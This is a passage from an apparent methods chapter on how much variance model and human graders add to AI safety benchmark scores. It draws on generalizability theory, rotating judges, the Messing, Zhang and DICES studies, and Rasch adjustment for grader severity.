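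A safety benchmark can have this problem even without a deliberately weak system. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, explains that a test can have high reliability overall and still be unreliable for the best models when nearly all its items are too easy for them. A set of blunt harmful requests may distinguish a careless model from a careful one but not help a regulator compare two careful models that refuse everything.

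The coefficient's scale is also misleading. Brennan calculates that raising it from 0.50 to 0.55 takes 22% more items, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 takes 111% more. He recommends reporting the error variances beside any coefficient. Evaluators should do this because the error variance doesn't improve when a weak system is added, and its square root, the standard error, is in the units of the score.

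### Differences too small to detect

Anand's main measure is the *minimum detectable difference*. It leaves out σ²_s, which Anand could estimate much less precisely than the error variance because the study had far fewer systems than ratings:

minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × relative error variance)

With 30 items, one judge and one run, it was between 0.58 and 1.24 points on the 0-to-5 scale. Anand then collected improvements that published papers claimed on benchmarks with model judges, and could convert 60 of them to the same scale. The median of those 60 was 0.28 points.

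Most of the 60 claimed score improvements came from tests that Anand had not measured, so the fairest comparison is with the 17 from MT-Bench. The median improvement among those 17 was 0.17 points, and all of them were below 0.54, the minimum detectable difference for that benchmark's 80 questions. For win rates, the median of 53 claimed improvements was 7.0 percentage points. A single judge could detect a difference of about 10 percentage points with the usual number of prompts, and 37 of the 53 improvements were smaller than the minimum detectable difference that applied to them.

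These comparisons are somewhat too harsh, partly because the 0.54 comes from the nine-judge universe, which includes a deliberately weak judge. With the six current judges and unlimited questions, the figure would be about 0.3 if the spread between systems stayed the same, and some of the 17 claims might exceed that. The comparisons also assume that a paper's claim extends to other judges. The minimum would be lower for a claim about one named judge.

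In another respect, the minimums are too small, because a true difference exactly equal to Anand's minimum would reach significance only about half the time. The usual 80% chance of detection requires a multiplier of 2.8 instead of 1.96, which makes every minimum 43% larger. An improvement below the minimum may still be real, but the evaluation can't distinguish it from chance.

### Rotating the graders

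Having every judge grade every answer multiplies the number of grading calls by the number of judges. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu et al., March 2026) avoids this by giving each answer to just one judge, in rotation. The evaluator shuffles the questions, gives the first answer to judge 1, the second to judge 2, and so on, and returns to judge 1 after the last judge. With five judges and the 80 questions of MT-Bench, each judge scores 16 answers, so the evaluation takes 80 calls instead of 400. Without shuffling, one judge could get too many questions of the same kind if the test lists them by topic.

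Every judge supplies the same share of the ratings, so strict and lenient judges balance out and the expected score is the panel's average. The same applies to a judge's general preference for one system, provided each system goes through a full rotation.

Zhu and colleagues compare rotation with two alternatives for an evaluator who can afford c judge calls per question. Write σ²_a for the variance between a system's repeated answers to one question, and let σ²_e include the judges' interactions. Leaving out the variance between questions, which is the same for all three, the variance of the score is

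all judges score each answer: (n_g σ²_a + σ²_e)/(n_i c)

one random judge per answer: (σ²_a + σ²_g + σ²_e)/(n_i c)

rotation: (σ²_a + σ²_e)/(n_i c)

Using all the judges removes the differences in severity but leaves fewer answers to average over. Random assignment allows more answers, but some judges get more of them than others by chance. Rotation avoids both problems. For Qwen 2.5 7B on MT-Bench, with five calls per question, the variance was 0.0070 using all the judges, 0.0067 with random assignment and 0.0044 with rotation. Across the five systems, rotation reduced the variance by 27% to 40% compared with random assignment.

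The rankings became more stable too. Zhu and colleagues repeatedly drew subsets of their data with five calls per question and compared the top system in each subset with the full panel's choice. The two differed in 51% of draws with a single judge, 33% with random judges, 27% with all five judges and 20% with rotation. With fifty calls per question, the top system was wrong in 0.2% of draws with rotation and still in about half with a single judge. On MindEval, a test of simulated mental health support whose scores include safety, a single judge gave the wrong top system in 20% of draws. The three methods that use several judges were never wrong there, because the systems' scores varied little between scenarios.

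These results treat the five judges as the whole population. If the judges are a sample from a larger group, rotation still helps because it frees ratings for more items, but the term σ²_g/n_g remains. The next table applies this term to the running example with 800 ratings. For the rotated designs, the evaluator estimates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the graders' averages by √n_g, and uses n_g − 1 degrees of freedom.

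| Design | Graders | Items | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points either side) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | 4 | 200 | 2.9 | 6.0 |
| Rotated | 4 | 800 | 2.1 | 6.8 |
| Crossed | 8 | 100 | 3.5 | 6.8 |
| Rotated | 8 | 800 | 1.8 | 4.3 |

With four graders, rotation reduces the standard error by a quarter but widens the interval, because the error must be estimated from only four grader averages. With eight graders, rotation narrows the interval by more than a third. For a claim about the panel alone, the standard error would be 1.4 points with either four or eight graders. When comparing two systems, the evaluator should give both answers to an item to the same grader, so that the grader's severity still cancels.

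Rotation requires 800 answers from the system instead of 100 or 200, but these are usually cheap to generate. A more serious drawback is that one rating per answer doesn't show which answers the graders disagree about. An evaluator can first have every grader rate a small crossed sample, use it as the G-study, and then rotate the graders over the remaining items. Rotation also doesn't correct mistakes that the whole panel makes. If all five judges overlook the same kind of harmful answer, their average rating will be wrong too, and the variance formulas won't detect the error.

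## How much variance model graders add

The running example uses assumed variance components, and Anand measured graders on general answer quality. Messing's April 2026 experiment is the most detailed measurement for safety ratings.

### Messing's safety experiment

Messing took 36 prompts from the public part of AILuminate, three for each of its 12 hazard categories, and collected answers from four systems: Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1. Dropping three answers left 141 prompt-answer pairs. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded every pair as safe or unsafe. Each grader judged each pair eight times for every combination of five grading-prompt wordings and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 calls.

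The item-by-grader interaction accounted for 43.9% of the variance in a single rating, more than any other source. The table compares each source's share of that variance with its share of the variance in the overall safe rate. The shares for the overall safe rate come from another version of the paper.

| Source | Share of one rating's variance | Share of the mean's variance |
|---|---|---|
| Grader severity | Below 1% | 43.8% |
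| Item-by-grader interaction | 43.9% | 16.7% |
| Grading-prompt-by-grader interaction | About 1% at most | 12.4% |
| Items within a hazard category | 18% | 20.8% |
| Residual | 28% | Below 1% |
| Hazard categories | 4% | Below 5% |
| Item-by-grading-prompt interaction | 4% | Below 5% |

The general effects of prompt wording and temperature were negligible in both columns. Severity has the largest share of the mean's variance because it is averaged over only three graders, while the interaction is averaged over 423 item-grader pairs. The three grader-related terms together make up 73% of the mean's variance. When Messing leaves out one grader at a time, their combined share ranges from 68% to 83%.

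The two versions also give different intervals. In April, Messing reported a safe rate of 94.2%, plus or minus 2.8 points, based on a standard error of 1.4 points that left out severity. Including severity, at 43.8% of the variance, raises the standard error to about 1.9 points. These figures imply that severity has a standard deviation of about 2 points, somewhat below the 3 points in the running example. With only three graders, the Satterthwaite method would give roughly four degrees of freedom and an interval of about plus or minus 5 points.

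Messing's items are prompt-answer pairs, so a grader's preference for one system's answers counts as part of the item-by-grader interaction. Anand points out that this design assesses label quality. A comparison of systems depends on the system-by-grader interaction, which Messing did not estimate separately.

### A few contested answers

About 94% of the ratings were "safe", and the graders disagreed mostly about borderline answers, such as whether a refusal was adequate. The interaction variance was about 0.024, which is what we would see if one grader consistently disagreed with the other two on about 10 of the 141 answers and all three agreed on the rest. The interaction's share rises to 87% in log-odds, but the number of contested answers is the same.

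Disagreement also varied by subject. The variance between repeated ratings was 0.001 for specialised advice and 0.033 for sex crimes, so the average for the whole benchmark is a poor estimate of the variance in any one category.

Model graders are also most likely to be wrong on the answers they disagree about. In a separate test, Messing compared three model graders with nine people on 50 answers about state institutions. The models matched the human majority every time on the third of answers where their ratings varied least, but only 54.6% of the time on the third where their ratings varied most. An evaluator with a limited budget for human review could therefore start with the answers on which the model graders disagree most.

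Messing's paper gives the interaction's share for the same three graders as 43.9% in the main experiment but 23.8% in the appendix. The lower figure comes from a follow-up with only 24 items, three prompt wordings and five repeats, 3,240 calls in total. The small number of contested answers helps explain the difference. If 10 answers in 141 are contested, a sample of 24 would typically contain one or two, and a single extra one can change the share a great deal.

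Messing ran the follow-up to check whether the disagreement came from mixing strong and weak graders. It produced the shares mentioned earlier, 60.6% for three frontier graders and 28.3% for three graders with downloadable weights. Messing concludes that the disagreement is genuine and does not come from differences in ability. The result is evidence against the idea that stronger graders would agree. But the gap between the two shares could depend on one or two answers, so it is weak evidence that frontier models in general disagree more.

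The frontier graders also differed more in severity, which made up 4.0% of the variance in their ratings, compared with 0.1% for the original three. With only 24 items, the interaction alone would produce about 1.7 of those 4.0 percentage points. In a larger evaluation, the remaining 2.3% adds more error to the mean than the interaction's 60.6%, because averaging over items reduces the interaction but not severity. With one grader and 141 items, severity would contribute 2.3% of a single rating's variance to the error of the mean, and the interaction would contribute 60.6/141, or 0.4%.

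### When the graders are fixed

The items-only interval already includes the item-by-grader interaction, so a large interaction doesn't make the interval wrong for a claim about one fixed grader. In Messing's data, the interaction adds a standard error of about 1.3 points with one grader and 0.8 with three, and more items would reduce both figures. A large interaction means that another grader would flag different answers, even if it flagged answers at the same overall rate.

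Messing nevertheless found that items-only standard errors were too small. For each of the 45 possible combinations of grader, prompt wording and temperature, Messing computed the items-only standard error and a fuller one that included all the estimated variance components. The items-only standard error was 43% smaller on average. Its 95% interval contained the average of all the combinations in 80% of cases (36 of 45), compared with 93% (42 of 45) for the fuller interval.

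The items-only interval leaves out anything that shifts a whole set of ratings, such as a grader's severity or the effect of a particular prompt wording on that grader. Those two account for 56% of the mean's variance in the table above, so they are a better explanation for the gap in coverage than the item-by-grader interaction. Messing attributes the gap to that interaction, which is hard to reconcile with the variance formula because the items-only interval includes the interaction term.

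The coverage figures are rough because the 45 combinations involve only three graders, with 15 combinations each. They may also be too favourable, because the target was an average over the same 141 items, so drawing different items could not move a score away from it. In the other version of the paper, Messing puts the shortfall in the standard error at 53% to 70% for the safety data and a set of political ratings.

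The political ratings show how much grader severity matters. On a 1-to-5 scale, the items-only standard error was 41% too small, about the same as for safety, but coverage fell to 49%. When the graders instead chose the more conservative of two answers, Claude Haiku chose the first answer 5% to 15% of the time and Gemini 55% to 71%, depending on the prompt and temperature. The average of these rates does not describe any grader's opinion, and a wider interval around it would not fix that. An evaluator should therefore look at each grader's rate before averaging.

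### More items, graders or repeats

In Messing's April projections, doubling the number of items would reduce the variance of the safe rate by 38.7%, and so the standard error by about 22%, whereas extra repeats would barely change either.

In the other version of the paper, Messing recommends adding graders first. According to the shares in the table, doubling the graders from three to six would cut the variance by about 36%, while doubling the items would cut it by about a fifth. The advice changes because the second calculation includes severity. An evaluator who wants the verdict of these three graders should add items, and one who wants a result for graders in general should add graders. (With severity included, Messing's interval is too wide for a claim about the fixed panel, and covers the true value 99% to 100% of the time in simulations.)

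Messing also plotted the cost of 360 possible designs against their standard errors. The table shows the main results, starting from the usual practice of one grader, one prompt and one run.

| Design | Cost, relative to the usual design | Reduction in standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 141 items, one prompt, one grader, one run | 1 | – |
| Fewer items, more graders | 1 | 9% |
| 141 items, three prompts, three graders, one run | 9 | 49% |
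| 141 items, five prompts, three graders, eight runs | 120 | About 5% more than the previous design |

The third design requires 1,269 grading calls and the fourth 16,920. The curve is nearly flat beyond about 1,000 calls. The design with the most calls still has only three graders and 141 items, so the extra calls mainly reduce terms that were already small.

### Rewording the grading prompt

The small effect of prompt wording that Messing found seems to conflict with *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026), which appeared in the same month. Zhang collected six systems' answers to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them with 12 different prompts. The prompts all used the same definition of harm but differed in whether they had the grader assess each claim separately, whether they gave it an expert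 persona, and how they worded the instructions.

The harmful rate of DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the grader's prompt. Most of that range came from the prompt's wording, which alone moved the rate by up to 20.1 points. One set of wordings, which included a "seasoned content safety specialist" persona, nearly always gave higher rates than the others.

Part of the conflict with Messing comes from how each study expresses the effect. DeepSeek's 12 rates have a standard deviation of 8.8 points, four times the items-only standard error of 2.2 points. But the same spread makes up only about 4% of the variance of a single rating, which would look negligible in a variance table.

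The rest probably comes from the answers. The prompt had little effect on systems that were nearly always safe, such as GPT-4.1, whose rate moved by 2.1 points. Messing's data is closer to this case. The effect also varied by subject, with the rate moving by 39.6 points for the 100 requests about copyright and by 5.4 points or less for every other category, including 4.3 for chemical and biological harms. Whether a paraphrase of a copyrighted text is harmful depends heavily on the grader's instructions, while working directions for a weapon leave less room for interpretation. Zhang had no human labels, so the study doesn't show which of the 12 prompts was most accurate.

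Zhang also divided the 12 prompts among three graders. The average harmful rate was higher with GLM-5 (14.2%) than with Sonnet (7.9%) or MiniMax M2 (8.6%) because GLM-5's prompts all used wordings that produce high rates. With those same prompts, Sonnet's average in the main experiment was 17.0%, so GLM-5 was the more lenient of the two. MiniMax M2 was also about 3 points more lenient than Sonnet with matching prompts. In this data, the wording mattered more than the choice among these three graders, since Sonnet's average over the six systems ranged from 5.7% to 17.6% depending on the prompt.

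### Do conclusions survive a change of grader?

A change in the measured rate matters less if the evaluator only wants to know which system is safer. The largest test of this is *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026), which used two graders to score 79 models' answers to 493 requests, most of them designed to get around a model's safeguards. One grader was a simple program that counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least ten characters and contained none of 30 refusal phrases. The other was GPT-4o-mini, which decided whether the answer gave substantive help.

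The average success rate was 51.3% when the program graded and 22.6% when GPT-4o-mini did. The two graders' rates for the same model differed by 28.8 percentage points on average, almost exactly the difference between the two averages, so the program must have given nearly every model the higher rate. Still, the two graders ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) of 0.87.

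Even with a correlation of 0.87, the graders disagree on the order of about one pair of models in six, if the rates roughly follow a normal distribution. The 79 models also range from systems that almost never complied to ones that often did, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. A regulator comparing two models that both rarely comply can't expect the graders to agree as often on their order.

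Changing the grader may change the size of a difference without changing its direction. Helm and colleagues tested defences that place an example of a refusal before the user's prompt. An example tuned on a model with similar behaviour blocked 4.1 percentage points more attacks than one tuned on a model from the same provider according to the program, but only 0.9 points more according to GPT-4o-mini. Both differences were statistically significant. In another comparison, examples tuned on a randomly chosen model were not significantly better than untuned ones according to the program (p = 0.26), but were significantly better according to GPT-4o-mini (p = 0.02).

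*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how much protection a guardrail adds, reports more stable results. The researchers graded the answers with GPT-5 nano, then regraded the stored answers with GPT-5 mini. For each model-attack pair, they compared the attack success rate in two test conditions. In all ten pairs where the rate was not near its limit, the difference kept its direction, and every comparison remained significant. However, the two graders are closely related, so this is a fairly easy test. When the researchers added frontier graders from three providers, the rates varied noticeably between graders. They differed in whether they classed an answer as harmful if it supplied the structure of an attack without the dangerous content.

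Zhang's rankings were stable only at one end. Kendall's τ averaged 0.89 across the 12 prompts with Sonnet as the grader and 0.74 with three graders. DeepSeek V3 was reliably the least safe, but GLM-5 and Sonnet often changed places. With one prompt, GLM-5's harmful rate was 26.6% and Sonnet's 19.4%, a significant difference by the usual items-only test. With another, the rates were 12.9% and 13.1%. (Zhang's text also calls MiniMax M2 reliably the safest, but the accompanying table shows its order with GPT-4.1 reversing in 51.5% of resamples.)

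| Study | What changed | Harmful or attack success rate | Ranking or direction | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm and colleagues | Phrase-matching program or GPT-4o-mini | 51.3% or 22.6% on average | Similar (ρ = 0.87) | Main result kept, another changed |
| *0%, 45%, or 99%* | GPT-5 nano or GPT-5 mini | Varied widely when other graders joined | Same direction in all ten pairs | Kept |
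| Zhang | 12 grading prompts, one grader | Up to 24.2 points apart | Least safe system kept, similar systems reversed | Changed for GLM-5 and Sonnet |

Large differences between systems therefore usually remain when the grader changes, while small ones often don't, as the crossed model predicts. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) found a system-by-grader interaction even among four systems derived from the same model, Mistral 7B, with a switch between common graders changing attack success rates by different amounts for different systems. The paper recommends reporting results from several graders, since grading takes little compute compared with running the attacks.

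How much graders appear to matter also depends on which systems are tested. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) divides the variance of safety scores among the system, the model that conducts the test and the grader. The system was the largest factor in every analysis. But in the analysis limited to three similar safety-trained systems, the grader's partial η² (the variance due to the grader divided by the sum of that variance and the unexplained variance) was 0.69. According to the paper, this figure probably overstates the problem for comparisons, because much of it reflects differences in grader severity that cancel out.

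Grader errors cancel only when the evaluator compares systems by differences, but MLCommons grades them by ratios. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* reports that its panel of model graders passed 16.4% of harmful answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as harmful. MLCommons warns against treating the absolute rates as precise but considers the panel stable enough for relative grades. Suppose those error rates applied to every answer, and the true harmful rate was 5% for a system and 10% for the reference system. The panel would report 40.2% and 42.5%. The order would be right, but the ratio would be 0.95 instead of 0.5, which would lower the system's grade from "Very Good" to "Good". The real effect may be smaller if the answers used to check the panel were harder to grade than usual.

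Repeating a comparison with a second grader from another provider is a cheap check, but its value depends on the second grader. Han and Kim tested it on their Chatbot Arena data, which concern general quality. When two inexpensive graders from different providers agreed on which system was better, their conclusion matched the human voters' 10 percentage points more often than a single grader's did. The whole gain came from filtering out the errors of one poor grader. Pairs that included that grader agreed in only 35% of comparisons, so an evaluator who chose it would have had no result for most comparisons.

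## How much variance human graders add

Evaluators often use people to check model graders, and some safety evaluations rely on people for every rating. But people disagree too, and because their time is expensive, most annotation projects use only three to five graders per conversation, as Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues note in *DICES Dataset* (2023). In their study, more than a hundred people rated the same conversations for safety, so we can see what a panel of three to five would miss.

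### Why people give different ratings

Some of the disagreement comes from how graders use the rating scale. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) describes two such habits: severity, which is the grader main effect in the crossed model, and *centrality*, a preference for the middle of the scale. A grader who gives only 3s, 4s and 5s on a 7-point scale makes good and bad systems look more alike. Yes/no ratings have no middle, but a grader who prefers not to commit can use an "unsure" option in the same way.

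Graders can also drift during a session. They might become stricter after a run of disturbing answers, or careless after three hours. The crossed model gives each grader one fixed severity, so drift is counted in the interaction and residual terms. If every grader sees the items in the same order, shared fatigue makes the later items look safer or more harmful than they are. Giving each grader a different random order prevents this.

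Graders' expertise and training also affect how much variance they add. Large testing companies employ trained, long-serving essay graders, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish cite research that found few large rater effects among them. AI developers more often hire crowd workers, or specialists on temporary projects, who may have less training and less reason to be careful. But even careful experts can disagree about whether an answer is harmful, and training can't remove that disagreement unless it specifies which view to take.

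### Adjusting for severity with the Rasch model

Educational researchers often separate a grader's severity from the quality of the work with the *many-facet Rasch model*. Suppose grader g rates answer i on criterion c, using categories numbered from worst to best. The log-odds of choosing category k instead of the one below it are

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_i − δ_c − ρ_g − τ_gk

Here θ_i is the quality of the answer, δ_c is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and ρ_g is the grader's severity. The threshold τ_gk is the point where this grader moves from one category to the next. Widely spaced thresholds indicate centrality, because the grader puts a wide range of answers in the middle categories.

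With yes/no ratings and a single criterion, the log-odds of "safe" reduce to θ − ρ. Suppose grader 1 rates only system A and marks 80% of its answers as safe, while grader 2 rates only system B and marks 85% as safe. Both also rated a common set of answers, which shows that grader 1 is strict (ρ = +0.5) and grader 2 lenient (ρ = −0.5). If all of a system's answers are equally safe, for simplicity, then

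θ_A = log(0.80/0.20) + 0.5 = 1.89

θ_B = log(0.85/0.15) − 0.5 = 1.23

On the probability scale, an average grader would mark 87% of A's answers and 77% of B's as safe. The adjustment changes the harmful rate from 20% to 13% for A and from 15% to 23% for B, which reverses their ranking.

Without the common set, the calculation couldn't separate grader 1's strictness from system A's quality. The adjustment matters much less in a fully crossed design, because every system has the same graders. The adjustment also can't replace the grader term in the interval. The model measures severity relative to the panel's average, so it can't show whether the whole panel is stricter than other acceptable graders.

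Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the statistical model to 6,312 ratings from an OpenAI study in which 15 trained graders scored news summaries from 1 to 7. Three graders were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe, and one of the severe graders also kept to the middle of the scale. On raw averages, T5 scored highest among the AI systems. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above every other system and the human-written summaries.

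The evidence about the graders is stronger than the evidence for the new ranking. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not estimate a joint version of the model, so they fitted it separately to each system's ratings. As a result, the adjusted scores may not share a common zero point across systems. They describe the results as a proof of concept.

### DICES: a hundred opinions on each conversation

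The DICES study used conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For DICES-350, the more balanced part of the study, 123 people in the United States rated the chatbot's last reply in all 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers from 12 groups, defined by three age ranges and four racial or ethnic categories, but ended up with 56 people in the youngest age range and 31 in the oldest. Each person answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations, and a single "yes" made the overall rating "unsafe". A second part, DICES-990, has 60 to 70 ratings from people in India and the United States for each of 990 conversations.

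The researchers removed 19 of the 123 graders for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining 36,400 ratings, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

In one conversation, the user wrote "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 104 graders, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among the 25 White graders, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black graders. A majority of three White graders drawn at random would call it unsafe about 29% of the time, and a majority of three Black graders about 79% of the time.

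That example comes from *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* by Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), who chose it because the groups differed so much. They also fitted a Bayesian model with crossed effects for graders and conversations to both parts of DICES, which contain 101,286 ratings by 252 people. Graders and conversations together accounted for 58.8% of the variance on the model's underlying scale. The other 41% comes from people's reactions to particular conversations and from inconsistency. The 58.8% combines differences in graders' severity with differences between conversations, so these shares don't show how far a harmful rate would move with another panel.

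Neither race nor gender alone had a clear effect on the ratings once the model held the other characteristics constant, but some combinations did. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation as unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White graders to report a problem. Age had a strong effect, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. In the text, older graders gave fewer "safe" ratings, but in a figure caption they gave fewer "unsafe" ones.

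Demographics and the phase of data collection together explained 28% to 30% of the variance. Much of this may be due to the phase, which had the largest effect, and the phases differed in their conversations as well as their people. Adding these factors to the model raised the share of variance explained only from 58.8% to 60.4%, so they mostly account for differences that the grader and conversation effects had already captured. An evaluator therefore can't remove grader variance just by balancing the panel's demographics, although balance prevents one group's views from dominating.

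The number of graders still matters a great deal. Suppose the share of conversations that each grader rates harmful has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across graders. Differences in strictness alone would then add a standard error of 1.5 points with 104 graders, 6.7 with five and 8.7 with three, however many conversations they rate.

### How many ratings per item?

Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology have simulated how many human ratings it takes to tell two AI systems apart. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted statistical distributions to existing human ratings and drew new ratings from them. In their simulation, system A rates items exactly as the human population does, while system B's ratings are slightly distorted. A good test should find that A matches people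 better.

Five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures. With 1,000 items, for example, the test needed at least 25 ratings per item to detect the difference in mean absolute error, which is the average gap between a system's mean rating of an item and the human mean. For a fixed total number of ratings, as many as 100 ratings per item could work better than fewer ratings of more items.

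The best split between items and ratings per item depends on the measure. Extra ratings make each item's average more precise, which directly improves the mean absolute error. The "wins" measure counts only the items on which system A is closer to the human average than system B. A small change in an item's average rarely changes which system is closer, so this measure benefits more from extra items.

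These simulations treat every rating as independent, as if each person rated only one item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, removed that assumption by resampling real ratings in two ways. The first method draws new graders separately for each item, which scatters a strict person's ratings, so their severity averages out like ordinary noise. The second keeps track of the graders. For DICES, it uses Owen's pigeonhole bootstrap, which keeps each person's ratings together. For a set of social media comments, in which the same people had rated batches of 20 comments for toxicity, it resamples whole batches.

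The table shows the smallest total number of ratings, among those tested, that gave a significant result when system B had 20% of its responses altered at random.

| Ratings and measure | Graders not tracked | Graders tracked |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy of the most common label | 25,000 | More than 50,000 |
| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity, accuracy of the most common label | 1,000 | 5,000 |
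| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 1,000 | 2,500 |

Tracking the graders at least doubled the required number in each case. This correction requires an identifier for each grader, so a study that records only how many people chose each label can't make it. Many public benchmarks leave out these identifiers.

When Pandita and colleagues repeated the analysis with DICES cut to five graders, the results resembled those for the toxicity comments, which have about five ratings each. A bootstrap can't draw opinions that nobody in the sample holds, so the low requirements for the toxicity data may be partly because so few people rated each comment.

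Pandita and colleagues summarise their earlier study of five sets of categorical labels, which found that adding ratings per item improved reliability more than adding items did. A total budget of 1,000 ratings or fewer could be enough with more than ten per item. This seems to conflict with the budget formula for a harmful rate, under which four or five graders worked best in the running example.

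The conflict comes mostly from differences in what the tests measure. The Google studies measure how well a system reproduces people's ratings of each item, so they need a precise human average for every item, whereas a harmful rate also averages over items. In the 2026 simulations, system B's errors also fall on items at random, so a few items reveal them as well as many would. With 30% of responses altered, the best design for the mean absolute error on DICES used 100 graders and only ten conversations. Ten conversations would be far too few to estimate how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. Evaluators should heed these studies' warning about tracking graders without adopting the figure of 100.

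### A reliable average from graders who disagree

Averaged ratings can be reliable even when individual graders disagree. In Messing's test with 50 responses about state institutions, the nine people judged which country each response favoured. Their individual agreement was only moderate (Krippendorff's α = 0.38), but the average of all nine had an *intraclass correlation* of 0.85, meaning that about 85% of the variance in the averaged ratings reflected real differences between responses.

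The two figures are consistent. If one grader has a reliability of r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of n graders:

reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r = 0.38, the average of nine graders' scores has a reliability of 3.42/4.04, or 0.85. Five graders would give 0.75 and three only 0.65, so a panel of the usual size would be much less reliable than the panel of nine.

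High reliability here means that the average score separates one response from another. It is weak evidence about the overall rate, because the averages would have separated the responses just as well if all nine graders had been equally biased towards one country. An α of 0.38 is therefore not a reason to discard a panel, nor does an intraclass correlation of 0.85 justify leaving the grader term out of the interval.

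### Are people more consistent than models?

Anand compared people and model judges on SummEval, a set of news summaries by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated summaries of the same 100 articles. The comparison divides the system-by-grader variance by the variance between systems to measure how much graders disagree about which systems are better. The last column gives the highest generalizability coefficient that one grader could reach with unlimited items.

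| Graders | System-by-grader variance, relative to system variance | Limit with one grader |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.07–0.13 | 0.88–0.93 |
| Experts | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Crowd workers | 0.67 | 0.60 |

By this measure, two model judges were as reliable as three experts. Anand acknowledges that SummEval covers a single, dated task and may overstate the models' reliability.

In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025), two trained examiners and seven AI models scored 120 language-exam texts by 30 students of Chinese. The human scores were more reliable, with a generalizability coefficient of 0.81, compared with 0.71 for the models, when there were two graders and two tasks of each type. The models ranged from ChatGPT-3.5 to o1 and are all well behind current ones, so the gap may since have closed or reversed.

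The variance components are more informative than the totals because they show that people and models disagreed in different ways. Scores ran from 0 to 6.

| Component | People, stories | Models, stories | People, emails | Models, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader severity | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.096 | 0.000 |
| Reactions to individual texts, and residual | 0.068 | 0.311 | 0.088 | 0.396 |

The examiners differed from each other in severity more than the models did, but the models reacted less predictably to individual texts. If safety ratings followed this pattern, models would be the better choice for estimating the rate of harmful answers from many items, because reactions to individual answers average out and severity doesn't. But the severity figure for people comes from only two examiners, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff found very large differences in leniency between model judges. Evaluators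 should therefore measure both kinds of variance in their own graders.

Model graders cost less than human graders. In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of instructing model graders, using expert-scored essays, two sets of biology tasks, and HarmBench. The simplest method, which gives the model one complete rubric, worked best. It reduced the average distance from the expert scores by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline model graders.

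The best model grader also came at least as close to the experts' grades as a small group of non-experts did, using less than a thousandth of the time and money. The non-experts graded essays and biology answers, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would grade harmful answers. Dev and colleagues recommend that developers use model graders to replace or supplement non-experts, after checking the model graders against experts.

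The RAND study measured how close grades were to expert scores. This differs from consistency, because graders can agree with each other and still be wrong. When Anand expanded a SummEval design from one model judge and ten articles to nine judges and 50 articles, the generalizability coefficient rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts (Kendall's τ) rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. The judges' top three systems matched the experts' in 23% to 32% of cases, compared with the 19% expected by chance.

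Adding crowd workers makes the crowd's harmful rate more precise, but it doesn't remove a systematic difference between the crowd and experts. In DICES-350, safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34% of the conversations. The experts called 30% of all conversations unsafe that the majority called safe, and the reverse happened for only 4%, so the experts' harmful rate was 26 percentage points higher than the majority-vote rate.

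### Disagreement as error or as information

Whether the crowd was wrong about those conversations depends on how we interpret disagreement among graders. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish treat it mainly as measurement error. On this view, a grader's habit of avoiding 1s and 7s is not evidence about the summary, and a system shouldn't rank lower because it happened to get strict graders. That is the reason for adjusting scores statistically and retraining graders. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest, for example, flagging graders below the 2.5th or above the 97.5th percentile on severity or centrality.

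Aroyo and colleagues argue that safety depends on social and cultural context, so a single correct label can hide what matters. The lynching example supports them, because a developer who saw only that 59% of graders called the reply unsafe would miss that Black and White graders disagreed about it. Retraining the graders until they agreed would remove the disagreement from the data but not among users. A percentile rule has a related problem, because it always flags someone, who may hold a sincere minority view.

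Neither side claims that all disagreement is of one kind. Aroyo and colleagues themselves removed careless graders, and say that researchers still need better ways to tell sincere differences from mistakes and badly designed tasks. Repeat ratings would help, because people who sincerely object to a reply will probably object again a week later, while careless clicks won't repeat reliably. But repeat ratings can't separate sincere objections from misunderstood instructions, since a grader who has misunderstood will also be consistent.

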